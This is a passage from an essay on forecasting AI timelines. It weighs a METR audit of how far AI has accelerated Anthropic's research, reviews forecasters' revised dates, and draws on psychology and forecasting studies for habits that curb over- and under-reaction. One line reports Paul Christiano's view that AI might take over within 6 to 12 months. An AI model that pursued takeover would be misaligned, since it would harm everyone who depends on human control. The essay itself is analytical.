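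That interval is narrower than METR's real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Most fitted the data about equally well, and they gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny adds that the ratio was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

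Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a checkable result. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

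METR then tried to find the cause of the acceleration. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster, but 凤凰网 notes that Anthropic redacted the specific evidence for this. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought other factors probably played a large role when it began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. Brinsa mentions one researcher who thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and another who said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code but now tried many more ideas.

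The cause of the acceleration matters a lot for timelines. If Anthropic sped up by hiring, it has to keep hiring faster to speed up again, but if the speedup came from its models, better models should speed up research further without extra staff.

The staff polls suggest an even larger effect, but they don't settle the question. The Indian Express reports that staff claimed a 12-fold productivity gain in October, double what they had claimed a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If they really were working 12 times as fast, Greenblatt's formula would put Anthropic's overall progress at about 2.9 times its normal speed, near the top of METR's range. METR put little weight on these answers, which staff gave by reacting to a Slack message with an emoji.

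METR also looked for bottlenecks. It saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its picture of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in the final version. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of a serious bottleneck at 30%, and thinks METR had an even chance of missing one that existed. Her estimate should fall to 18%:

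(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.18

### What was already public

A reader could have learned much of this before 5 November. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted data the researchers had held back. Three of the four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. But OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, during the period METR used as its slow baseline. Someone who had taken Epoch's finding into account may therefore not have accounted for a second acceleration that began in late 2025.

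The first public sign of that second acceleration was the jump in AECI with Claude Mythos Preview, also in April. People disagreed about what it meant. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index and Epoch's differed. His best guess was that Anthropic's contained more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps on its own, and he thought these mattered more for AI speeding up its own development. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview might simply be a much larger model, in which case progress might slow again once computing power returned to its trend. Anthropic might also have tuned its models to its own benchmarks.

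| Date in 2026 | What the public could read |
|---|---|
| April | Epoch AI finds strong evidence of acceleration across the industry |
| April | Anthropic's index jumps with Mythos Preview |
| June | Anthropic reports that its engineers contribute 8 times as much code |
| August | Anthropic writes that AI makes its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| About late September | Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 puts the speed-up at 1.5 times or more |
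| Before 5 November | Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5 puts it at about 1.7 times |

The August statement came from Anthropic's risk report. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident that the speed-up was below 2, because its models were nearing the maximum score on its most concrete tests. Brinsa writes that the private version of the report put the central estimate of the speed-up at just under 2, though Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

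METR (2026) had also warned in May that Anthropic's argument about risk overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. So the idea that partial automation might matter was public six months before METR measured its effect.

### What METR added

The scores of Models 2, 3 and 4 were new, and they made a lasting change in the rate of progress look more likely than a one-time jump with Mythos Preview. METR's finding on computing power also counts against the explanation that Anthropic had merely built a larger model. A forecaster who had been waiting to see whether progress would return to its earlier rate had good reason to change her mind in November.

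METR's view of the cause was new as well, but the public can check very little of it. For a forecaster, 80% is the opinion of a few well-informed people who called it a guess. She can still use it. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Lifland and colleagues used this figure, which is easy to confuse with the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card, an earlier estimate of the whole speed-up. By Greenblatt's formula, AI would have to make staff about 3.7 times as fast at all their work to speed up overall progress by that much. If AI accounted for only 40% of the acceleration, it would make progress about 1.4 times as fast.

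The last addition was an outside judgement from METR, whose staff had expected diminishing returns and the need for ever more computing power to prevent a large acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the report, includes their remark that a clear acceleration would be surprising for these reasons. A reviewer's judgement is better evidence when the data changed her mind than when it confirmed her prediction, because a reviewer who doubted an acceleration is less likely to have been looking for one.

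### How far the estimate should move a forecaster

The formula for K gives a rough answer. It works best here on a logarithmic scale, because doubt about a speed-up is closer to a percentage than to a fixed amount. METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and a 95% interval covers about 3.92 standard deviations:

report error = ln(2.8 / 1.5) / 3.92 = 0.16

A forecaster whose own spread is 0.2, or roughly 20% either way, then has

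K = 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.16²) = 0.04 / 0.0656 = 0.61

new estimate = old estimate × (1.9 / old estimate)^0.61

She moves to about 1.8 if she had expected a speed-up of 1.7, and to about 1.6 if she had expected 1.2. Since the confidence interval leaves out many of METR's doubts, she might prefer the range of 1.3 to 3. If she treats that as an 80% interval, the report error is 0.33 and K falls to 0.27.

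| Speed-up expected before the report | After it, with an error of 0.16 | After it, with an error of 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.59 | 1.36 |
| 1.7 | 1.82 | 1.75 |

The second row needs some care because METR reached 1.9 by adding newer models to the data behind the Haiku card's 1.7. A forecaster who took her 1.7 from the card should replace it with 1.9 rather than average the two, because METR's estimate includes the older scores. For the same reason, she should not treat the two figures as independent confirmation of the acceleration. If she had expected the newer models to push the figure above 1.7, part of the rise was already in her forecast, and she should shorten her timeline even less than the table suggests.

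If nothing else changes, these revisions bring a forecast date forward by months rather than years. Suppose a milestone is 45 AECI points away, and the old rate was 15 points a year. Reaching it would take 30 months at 1.2 times that rate and about 23 months at 1.59 times. For a forecaster who raised her estimate from 1.7 to 1.82, the same report would bring the date forward by little more than a month. Even raising it from 1.2 to 1.9 would shorten the wait by only 11 months. To justify a change of several years, she would have to conclude that the acceleration will continue to build, or that the models are already much closer to the milestone than she had thought.

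### The AI Futures Project's new dates

Lifland and his colleagues drew both conclusions. In an X post quoted on thezvi, Lifland wrote that his median for Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) had moved from about 2030 to 2027. His co-authors also expected it that year if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially, and the group's estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They called METR's report the biggest reason for the change, but not the only one.

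They estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
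| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first four methods extend a recent trend and leave out any further speed-up from AI on the way to SAR, so they could put SAR too late. But a trend in staff's self-reports could also make SAR seem too close, for the reasons METR's trial with programmers showed.

The last method starts from the Project's existing model, which produces many possible futures with different assumptions, and keeps only those in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. SAR came earlier in these futures, partly because AI's research taste usually started out better. In the median one, AI's research taste already matched a typical researcher's in September. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May made SAR arrive later, because the futures that remained had slower growth.

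Very few of the modeled futures matched METR's estimate. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive, the chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November was less than 4%. That figure is the model's output with his inputs, though some readers took it as his personal opinion. His overall forecasts include other considerations.

If a report gives a result that a forecaster thought 4% likely, she has to doubt the report as well as her forecast. Suppose she expects a speed-up of 1.2, with a spread of 0.2, and so gives a speed-up of 1.7 or more almost exactly a 4% chance. If she then reads a report of 1.7 with an error of 0.16, the K formula implies that she should raise her estimate to about 1.5 and the chance of 1.7 or more to 14%. If she instead discarded every future that doesn't match 1.7, she would be treating the reported figure as certain.

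Lifland and colleagues acknowledged this by framing their comparison as what follows if METR is right. They spent part of the update asking why their model had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusion. If the model's spread was too narrow, they had good reason to move further than the formula suggests. The straight-line methods also gave 2027 or 2028 without relying on the 4%. But February 2027 is best read as the date that follows if METR's estimate is exactly right.

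The Project also compared the estimate with the scenario *AI 2027* and found that AI was speeding up progress about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. In August it had thought that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. The two comparisons use different measures, which explains some of the apparent reversal.

### Other reactions

Other people who follow AI closely also shortened their timelines. thezvi describes three days of talks by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought AI was on course for very rapid progress and might take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's graph of research automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

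Todd and the AI Futures Project both used Anthropic's graph, so their agreement on that method should count as only one piece of evidence. The graph was also public before METR's report, so anyone could have extended it in October and reached a similar date.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, compared the report with Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her conclusion matters for what Anthropic should do next, but it adds little to METR's estimate for forecasting timelines, because it rests on the same evidence.

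Some reactions relied on weaker evidence. In his introduction to the German reprint, Patrick Wood mentioned that the word "acceleration" appears 153 times in METR's text, and shortened the doubling time of his own measure of AI capability from 3.1 months to 3.0. A report about whether research has accelerated would use the word often even if it found no acceleration, so the count has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

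Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecast, towards faster progress and fewer bottlenecks. He had complained the most loudly that others updated too late, but his dates were still later than theirs. He thought the chance of SAR in 2027 was somewhat below 50%, and he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down. He also worried that some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

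### Was it priced in?

Mowshowitz argued that forecasters should have made many of these updates months earlier. The AI Futures Project is a good test of this because it published its last pre-report forecast on 16 August, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its timelines had barely changed.

Two days before that, Benzinga had reported Anthropic's statement that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. A speed-up of 1.7 fits that statement, which appeared in a risk report, where the company had more reason to play down the acceleration than to exaggerate it. On that evidence, a less than 4% chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November looks too low, and Mowshowitz has a fair point. The forecasters may have finished most of their work before the risk report came out, but that would explain a delay of only days or weeks.

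The more precise figures came later. Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 card about six weeks before METR's report, so "months ago" is too strong for anyone who needed a number. The K formula gives the share of the revision that was due by then. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1.2 in August, with a spread of 0.2, and then reads the Haiku card's figure of 1.7. If she thinks the card's error is also 0.2, K is 0.5 and she moves to about 1.4. When METR's 1.9 replaces the card's figure, she moves to 1.6. On the logarithmic scale, she should have made about 60% of the total revision before METR published its report.

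That share depends on how far she trusts Anthropic. If she doubts the company's figures and sets the error at 0.4, the card moves her only to 1.3, and about 75% of the revision has to wait for METR. Much of the disagreement between Mowshowitz and the people he criticised may therefore be about the company's honesty and competence rather than about AI. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic and OpenAI had been telling everyone that their internal information pointed to short timelines, and that he took them at their word.

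METR compared the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the published figures were, if anything, too low. A forecaster who had discounted those figures as hype should trust the next ones somewhat more, at least when they appear in a safety document, but one audit of one company does not justify dropping the discount altogether.

Before 5 November, forecasters might have guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration and that METR would find no bottleneck, as Mowshowitz largely did, but they did not yet have METR's findings on either point. Those findings were still informative to a forecaster who accepted the Haiku card in full but suspected that the acceleration came from Anthropic hiring a lot of people.

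How much the report surprised forecasters also depended on what they had expected. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The report was a large surprise to him but a small one to anyone who had already extrapolated Anthropic's automation graph. Mowshowitz conceded that a major update after the report was probably wise, though he thought needing one revealed an earlier mistake.

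### Reasons to doubt the estimate

METR acknowledged that the redactions force readers to rely on its judgement more than they should. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. If outsiders could see it, some might reach a lower or higher figure than METR did.

The redactions limited what METR could show, but Anthropic did not control METR's conclusions. In the full statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that exact details of the speed-up could serve as a roadmap for other labs. That reason is plausible if the acceleration was real, but makes less sense if the hidden evidence showed little acceleration, so the redactions may count slightly in favour of METR's conclusion.

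METR also depends on the companies it examines for access, and a company it embarrasses may refuse access next time. This could bias the estimate in either direction. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome rapid progress, but the finding also raised awkward questions about the company's safety thresholds. METR's criticism of the August risk report suggests that it was willing to displease Anthropic.

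A more serious doubt is that the ratio of 1.9 could be high because Anthropic used to be slow rather than because it is now fast. METR listed an unusually low growth rate from 2023 to 2025 as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration, and Naam thinks much of the company's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, AI sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.3, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected.

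Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, since Anthropic could have spent more on staff, data and experiments. But the more of the acceleration those inputs explain, the less AI can have contributed, and the weaker the case that the acceleration will lead to further acceleration. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

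METR could also have underestimated the pace of progress. According to uncutnews.ch, METR thought it might be giving too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. AECI had also sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. And if AI takes over more research tasks, progress should speed up beyond the rate METR measured.

### Benchmarks and real work at OpenAI

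Naam's main objection is that benchmark scores, including those behind AECI, are weak evidence of what AI can do in a working laboratory. He used figures that OpenAI first published in September and revised on 18 November, which show how often its agents succeed at research tasks of different lengths. He calculated that the agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, even after he allowed for unclear instructions and faulty tools. In similar data from Google, the figure was around 9 minutes.

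Estimates based on capability scores and METR's time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR measures a task by how long it would take a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the project might need only a tenth of the time. That could explain a factor of 10 of the gap, leaving more than a factor of 3 unexplained at OpenAI.

A constant gap would delay every milestone in a forecast by the same amount. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if the time horizon doubles every four months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would weaken the case for short timelines more, because extending the benchmark trend would then overstate AI's ability by more each year.

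OpenAI's data bear more on the date of SAR than on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. METR asked how much faster the models were improving, while OpenAI measured how much of its research they could do alone. The two results can both be right, since Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their work mainly by assisting them, and a very good AI assistant can double a company's pace long before anyone would let it do all the work alone. A forecaster who extends AECI to find the date of SAR assumes that progress on well-specified tasks will carry over to open-ended research, and OpenAI's figures are a reason to push that date later.

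The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, some months after Lifland and his colleagues now expect SAR. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's goal is not the same as SAR and companies can miss their goals, but the people who set this goal can see OpenAI's unreleased models.

None of the revised forecasts described here moved to later dates, although Naam argued that the new data called for slower ones. Anthropic's own analysis could change some of them again. McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would publish it "in the coming weeks", covering how fast the company was progressing and where it stood against its safety policy. The analysis will presumably use many of the same scores and internal records that METR saw, so another estimate near 1.9 should hardly change anyone's forecast. Forecasters would learn more from the evidence on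 hiring, data and computing power that Anthropic removed from METR's report, because it would help them judge whether 80% was a good guess.

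## Habits that limit over- and under-reaction

After METR's report, Mowshowitz complained that other forecasters had updated too late, and worried that some were now updating too much. People make both mistakes, and experiments partly explain when they make each one.

### When people move too far and when they move too little

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin traced over- and under-reaction to the same cause. People pay too much attention to how extreme the evidence is, and too little to how reliable it is or how much of it there is. A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate tends to make readers overconfident, while a slight advantage in a very large sample tends to leave them underconfident. Tversky described this work in *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), and the pair published it in 1992.

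Suppose a new model succeeds at either 60% or 40% of a lab's research tasks. Each success multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Three successes in three attempts and ten successes in seventeen are therefore equally strong evidence for the higher rate, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. The perfect record looks far more impressive and is more likely to appear in a leaked demonstration.

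Tversky and Griffin asked 111 students to predict twelve events in the next two weeks, such as football results. The students were 77% confident on average but right only 62% of the time. Another 60 students predicted their own answers to a later opinion poll, a subject on which they had much more evidence. They were 81% confident on average and right 87% of the time.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, measured the errors more exactly. They told 500 people that a computer had randomly picked one of two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. Each person saw the suit of one card and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. The economists varied the card's likelihood ratio from roughly 1.02 to 20 by changing the mix of suits.

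Almost everyone moved in the right direction. But people treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as informative. They got it about right when the likelihood ratio was 1.8. This formula fits their average answers, with ln for the natural logarithm:

ln(ratio they acted on) = 0.88 × [ln(true ratio)]^0.76

The table applies the formula to a forecaster who starts with a 25% probability for the fast scenario.

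| True likelihood ratio | Ratio she acts on | Correct new probability | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 27% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 33% | 34% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 57% | 51% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 87% | 72% |

The small errors in the first two rows add up. Ten independent pieces of news, each with a ratio of 1.1, should take her from 25% to 46%. If she overreacts to each one, she ends up at 59%.

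According to the economists, people usually know which way news should move their beliefs but not how far, so they make a moderate change, which is too large for weak news and too small for strong news. The error was smaller among people who had practised the task for longer.

People also overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence outside the card game. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Prices from about 260,000 sporting events on a betting exchange moved too much early on and too little near the end. So did the probabilities implied by some twenty years of options on the American stock market, where the excess movement disappeared about two weeks before the options expired.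 A forecast of a distant milestone probably resembles a forecast made early in a game, since most weekly news is weak evidence about the milestone.

People also react too little to a long run of modest results. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI had a fixed accuracy on each task, which people estimated and re-estimated as they saw it succeed or fail. Across 7,200 trials, their estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires.

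Participants also carried their opinions of the AI from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task thinking the AI was 10 points more accurate began the next one expecting it to be 3 or 4 points more accurate, although the tasks were quite different. A forecaster who has watched a model write excellent code could easily make the same mistake about its research judgement.

Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information underreacted when judging the present situation but overreacted when forecasting future outcomes. A reader of METR's report could therefore raise her estimate of Anthropic's current pace too little yet bring forward her date for Automated Coder (AC) too much. If she writes down the two estimates separately, she can at least check that the second follows from the first.

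### Forecasters who take small steps

Laboratory tasks have known right answers, but they are unlike most real forecasting. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament on world politics that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The forecasters answered 481 questions, typically open for about three months, and could change their probabilities at any time.

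The researchers measured how often each person changed a forecast and by how many points. They scored accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

Brier score = 2 × (1 − probability given to the correct answer)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. The researchers measured people's habits on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half, so that luck on a few questions would not produce a false link between the two.

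| How people changed their forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent changes | 0.29 |
| Large, frequent changes | 0.37 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 0.39 |
| Large, infrequent changes | 0.43 |

Compared with others answering the same questions, the first group did about half a standard deviation better than average and the last group about half a standard deviation worse. "Frequent" is a modest standard here, because the average person made only two forecasts per question, including the first. The average change was 20 points. Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers, made about five forecasts per question, with an average change of 11 points.

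Forecasters who made small changes had mostly made better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Making smaller changes would therefore not necessarily improve a forecaster's accuracy. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with every change up to 30% smaller, the scores got worse by as much as 4%. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by 0.3%, so if anything, people had changed their forecasts slightly too little.

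The best evidence that the habit itself helps comes from an experiment in which the project gave an hour of training to a randomly chosen half of its forecasters. The trained forecasters were more accurate, and their changes were 12% smaller. By the researchers' estimate, the smaller changes accounted for 29% of the gain in accuracy. But the training also taught people to start from historical base rates and combine several sources, which could have improved their forecasts and made large corrections unnecessary. The researchers warned against simply advising people to make small changes.

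People who made frequent changes to their forecasts started out no more accurate than anyone else, but their final forecasts were much better. They also followed more news, which may explain some of the difference. Entering the same number again did not help, and people who did this often were slightly less accurate.

News from labs may also arrive less gradually than news about world politics. Atanasov and colleagues cautioned that their results might not hold in fields such as drug trials, where a few announcements carry most of the information. METR's report on Anthropic was arguably such an announcement.

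### Testing a record for too much movement

A forecaster can check her own record for overreaction without knowing what the right forecasts would have been. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) compares two quantities. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. If she follows Bayes' rule, her expected movement must equal her expected fall in uncertainty.

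The proof is short. Let p be her probability now and q her probability after the next piece of news. By conservation of expected evidence, the average of q is p, so

average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p²

p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q) = average of q² − p²

The first line is the expected movement and the second is the expected fall in uncertainty. The forecaster waiting for an engineer's post had a 37.5% chance of raising her estimate from 25% to 40% and a 62.5% chance of lowering it to 16%. Both quantities are therefore 0.0135, so she satisfies the rule.

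Now suppose that her probability for AC by the end of 2028 goes from 30% to 45%, back to 30%, and up to 45% again. Each change adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to her movement, for a total of 0.0675. Yet after three changes her uncertainty has risen by 0.0375, from 0.21 to 0.2475.

A careful forecaster could easily produce the same series, even though it looks bad. A forecast of 30% can have up to a 67% chance of rising to 45%, and a forecast of 45% can have up to a 79% chance of falling back to 30%, so the whole series could have a probability as high as 35%. The rule concerns averages, and some honest forecasters will change their estimates a lot because the news pointed one way and then the other.

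Augenblick and Rabin also calculate how much a single series of estimates must move before it looks suspicious. For a question that starts at 30% and stays open until the answer is known, their formula gives a Bayesian at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.5, which is equivalent to about 110 swings of 15 points. The formula is cautious and the true limit is probably much lower, but three swings are still far below it. Too little movement is even harder to detect, because someone waiting for a rare announcement may rightly shift by a fraction of a point each month for years.

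The test becomes useful when she pools many questions. She adds up the movement over all of them and divides it by the total fall in uncertainty. A result of 1.2 means 20% more movement than there should be, which is what Augenblick and Rabin found on average among more than 3,000 people in the same forecasting tournament. Their rule of thumb is to trust the result only if total movement is at least 3. To reach that with questions that start at 30%, she would need about 15 settled ones. She would need more if they all depend on the same news, as questions about AI progress often do.

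Forecasters can swing too much along the way and still stop short of the right answer, so the excess movement can be consistent with the finding that people in the tournament moved slightly too little. Mood can produce such swings. If a forecaster's stated probability is randomly off by about 5 points each month, this adds around 0.005 to her monthly movement, or 0.06 over a year. For a question that started at 30%, that is more than a quarter of the total movement it should ever have.

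Passing the test doesn't make a forecast good, because a person who ignores half the evidence but reacts sensibly to the rest will pass. The test also needs probabilities of a fixed event, such as AC by the end of 2028. It doesn't work on a record of median dates, because dates have no natural scale from 0 to 1, and a two-year shift may be large for one forecaster and trivial for another.

### How often a forecast should move

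The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how often to expect a change. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa imagines a person who gives an AI catastrophe a 50% chance and then moves one point at a time until she knows the answer. The squares of her changes must add up to 0.25 on average, and each one-point change contributes 0.0001, so she should expect 2,500 changes. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, she will change her estimate four or five times a week on average.

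Changes twice as large should happen a quarter as often. One reader's estimate of the probability of catastrophe often moved by 5 percentage points within one to three weeks. On Kwa's assumptions, the reader should have expected about 100 such changes in ten years, or slightly less than one a month, and concluded that they had been changing their estimate too much.

A commenter named Lawrence replied that beliefs need not move in even steps. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years, that it is equally likely to come at any time in that period, and that nothing will give any warning. In a typical week, her probability changes by about 0.1 percentage points. It changes by more than one point only in the week the catastrophe happens, so she should expect, on average, only 0.5 such weeks over the ten years.

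Kwa and Lawrence agreed that the answer depends on how the evidence arrives. Kwa thought there is enough evidence about AI to justify many small changes. Lawrence was unsure that most people should make them, but found it plausible for people who learn a lot about AI every week. They agreed that a well-informed person is very unlikely to get no warning at all, and that weekly changes of one point remain common even if occasional big jumps account for up to half the variance. They advised against aiming for a one-point change every week, because this encourages people to fixate on individual news stories.

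Timeline forecasts probably change both gradually and in rare jumps. If a forecaster gives AC by the end of 2028 a 30% chance with two years to go, and news arrives evenly, her estimate should typically move about 9 percentage points a month. If she is waiting for one decisive announcement, her estimate will mostly decline slightly. In the earlier example of a month-long research project, the rare announcement accounts for more than nine-tenths of the expected movement in her estimate. A flat record therefore doesn't prove that she is stubborn, but she should be able to name the event that would change her estimate sharply.

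### Before the news arrives

None of these studies tested a routine for forecasting AI timelines, so any advice drawn from them is partly guesswork. The easiest precaution is for a forecaster to write down, before a release, what she expects and how she would respond to each result. People are usually right about the direction of news and wrong about its strength, and strength is easier to judge before seeing a dramatic result. For example, a forecaster who gives AC by the end of 2028 a 30% chance might write down, before another audit of a lab, how each possible finding would change that estimate.

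| Speed-up the audit finds | Chance of this result | Her forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 25% | 20% |
| 1.5 to 2.2 | 50% | 30% |
| Above 2.2 | 25% | 50% |

The weighted average of the last column is 32.5%, not her current 30%, so either her current forecast is a little low or she is planning to react too strongly to the highest result. Going from 30% to 50% implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3. She can ask whether such an audit is 2.3 times as likely if AC arrives by 2028 as it is if AC doesn't.

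This takes perhaps half an hour, which is too long to do for every minor release. It also fails if she didn't think to list the important finding. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, would not fit anywhere in her table.

For larger questions, a forecaster can agree on thresholds with a colleague months in advance. A threshold mainly protects against underreaction, because people tend to update too little on strong evidence and can always find a reason why a result doesn't count. Greenblatt's 2025 test of whether engineers would be 3 times as fast by June 2026 was a threshold of this kind.

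It also shows the difficulty, because people can disagree about whether the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff later reported were real. A good threshold specifies what will be measured and who will measure it. Even then, the measure may stop being informative, as a benchmark does once models reach the maximum score. A speed-up of 2.9 is also almost as informative as one of 3.1, so crossing the threshold should prompt her to do a full review rather than change her dates automatically.

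### While the news is coming in

Scheduled reviews, such as the AI Futures Project's roughly quarterly updates, catch evidence that never seems important enough to act on by itself. In Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler's card experiment, people reacted less to several cards than to one card that carried the same information. A review lets the forecaster consider several months of modest results together and makes her account for expected news that has not arrived.

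Monthly reviews make sense for a milestone that may be two years away, and quarterly ones for a milestone that is probably decades away. Reviews take time, and they can tempt a forecaster to change the number just to have something to show for the meeting, or to approve the old number without thinking. To avoid both, she can make a fresh forecast before looking at the previous one, and then explain the difference.

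Between reviews, a forecaster should keep a log of the evidence she has already counted. Each entry needs a date, the claim, its original source, the likelihood ratio she gave it and the estimate it changed. When a lab confirms a leak, she can then look up the ratio she gave the rumour and replace it. She can also use the log to see when three articles rest on the same anonymous post. The log is tedious to keep, and its numbers are guesses even though they look exact. If she logs five results from one model as five independent items, she will still double count evidence.

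A forecaster should log an unconfirmed leak at once but wait two weeks before changing her forecast. In that time, better evidence may turn up, as it did after the Claude Mythos leak, or the excitement may fade, as it did among investors after the average takeover rumour.

A forecaster can use the Brier score to decide whether to wait before updating on a leak. If the evidence justifies a probability of p and she reports q instead, her expected score is worse by 2(p − q)². If an anonymous post about a new training method should move her from 25% to 33%, staying at 25% worsens her expected score by 0.014. Treating the post as though she had watched the event herself would take her to 57% and worsen it by 0.113, about eight times as much. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if she would otherwise make that mistake with more than about one leak in eight. If she can reliably give a rumour a likelihood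 ratio of 1.5 and stop there, she has no need to wait.

### Scoring predictions that resolve soon

AC will arrive once at most, and possibly not for years, so a forecaster gets almost no feedback on her timeline. She can get more feedback by forecasting short-term questions. Before a model comes out, she might predict its AECI score, its METR time horizon, or the speed-up reported in its system card. Accuracy in the forecasting tournament was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.75 between people's scores on two halves of the questions, so a decent record on short-term questions is some evidence of skill.

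A forecaster needs a good number of predictions to check her calibration. If she makes 40 independent predictions at 75% and is perfectly calibrated, luck will typically move her success rate by about 7 points. A success rate of 60% would then be a fairly clear sign of overconfidence, but after only ten predictions it would mean very little.

She can also test whether she overreacts by copying Atanasov and colleagues' recalculation. For each settled question, she takes her first and last forecasts, makes the change between them 30% larger in one version and 30% smaller in another, and scores both. A forecast that went from 30% to 45% becomes 49.5% in the first version and 40.5% in the second. If the smaller changes would have scored better over dozens of questions, she has probably been overreacting.

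The main drawback of short-term questions is that they can draw attention away from the ones that matter. Predictions of release dates and benchmark results are easy to score, but a forecaster can become very good at them while knowing little about what it takes to automate research. She should choose questions that bear on the estimates in her timeline, such as coding uplift or its doubling time, even though they are harder to settle.

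### When waiting is the wrong choice

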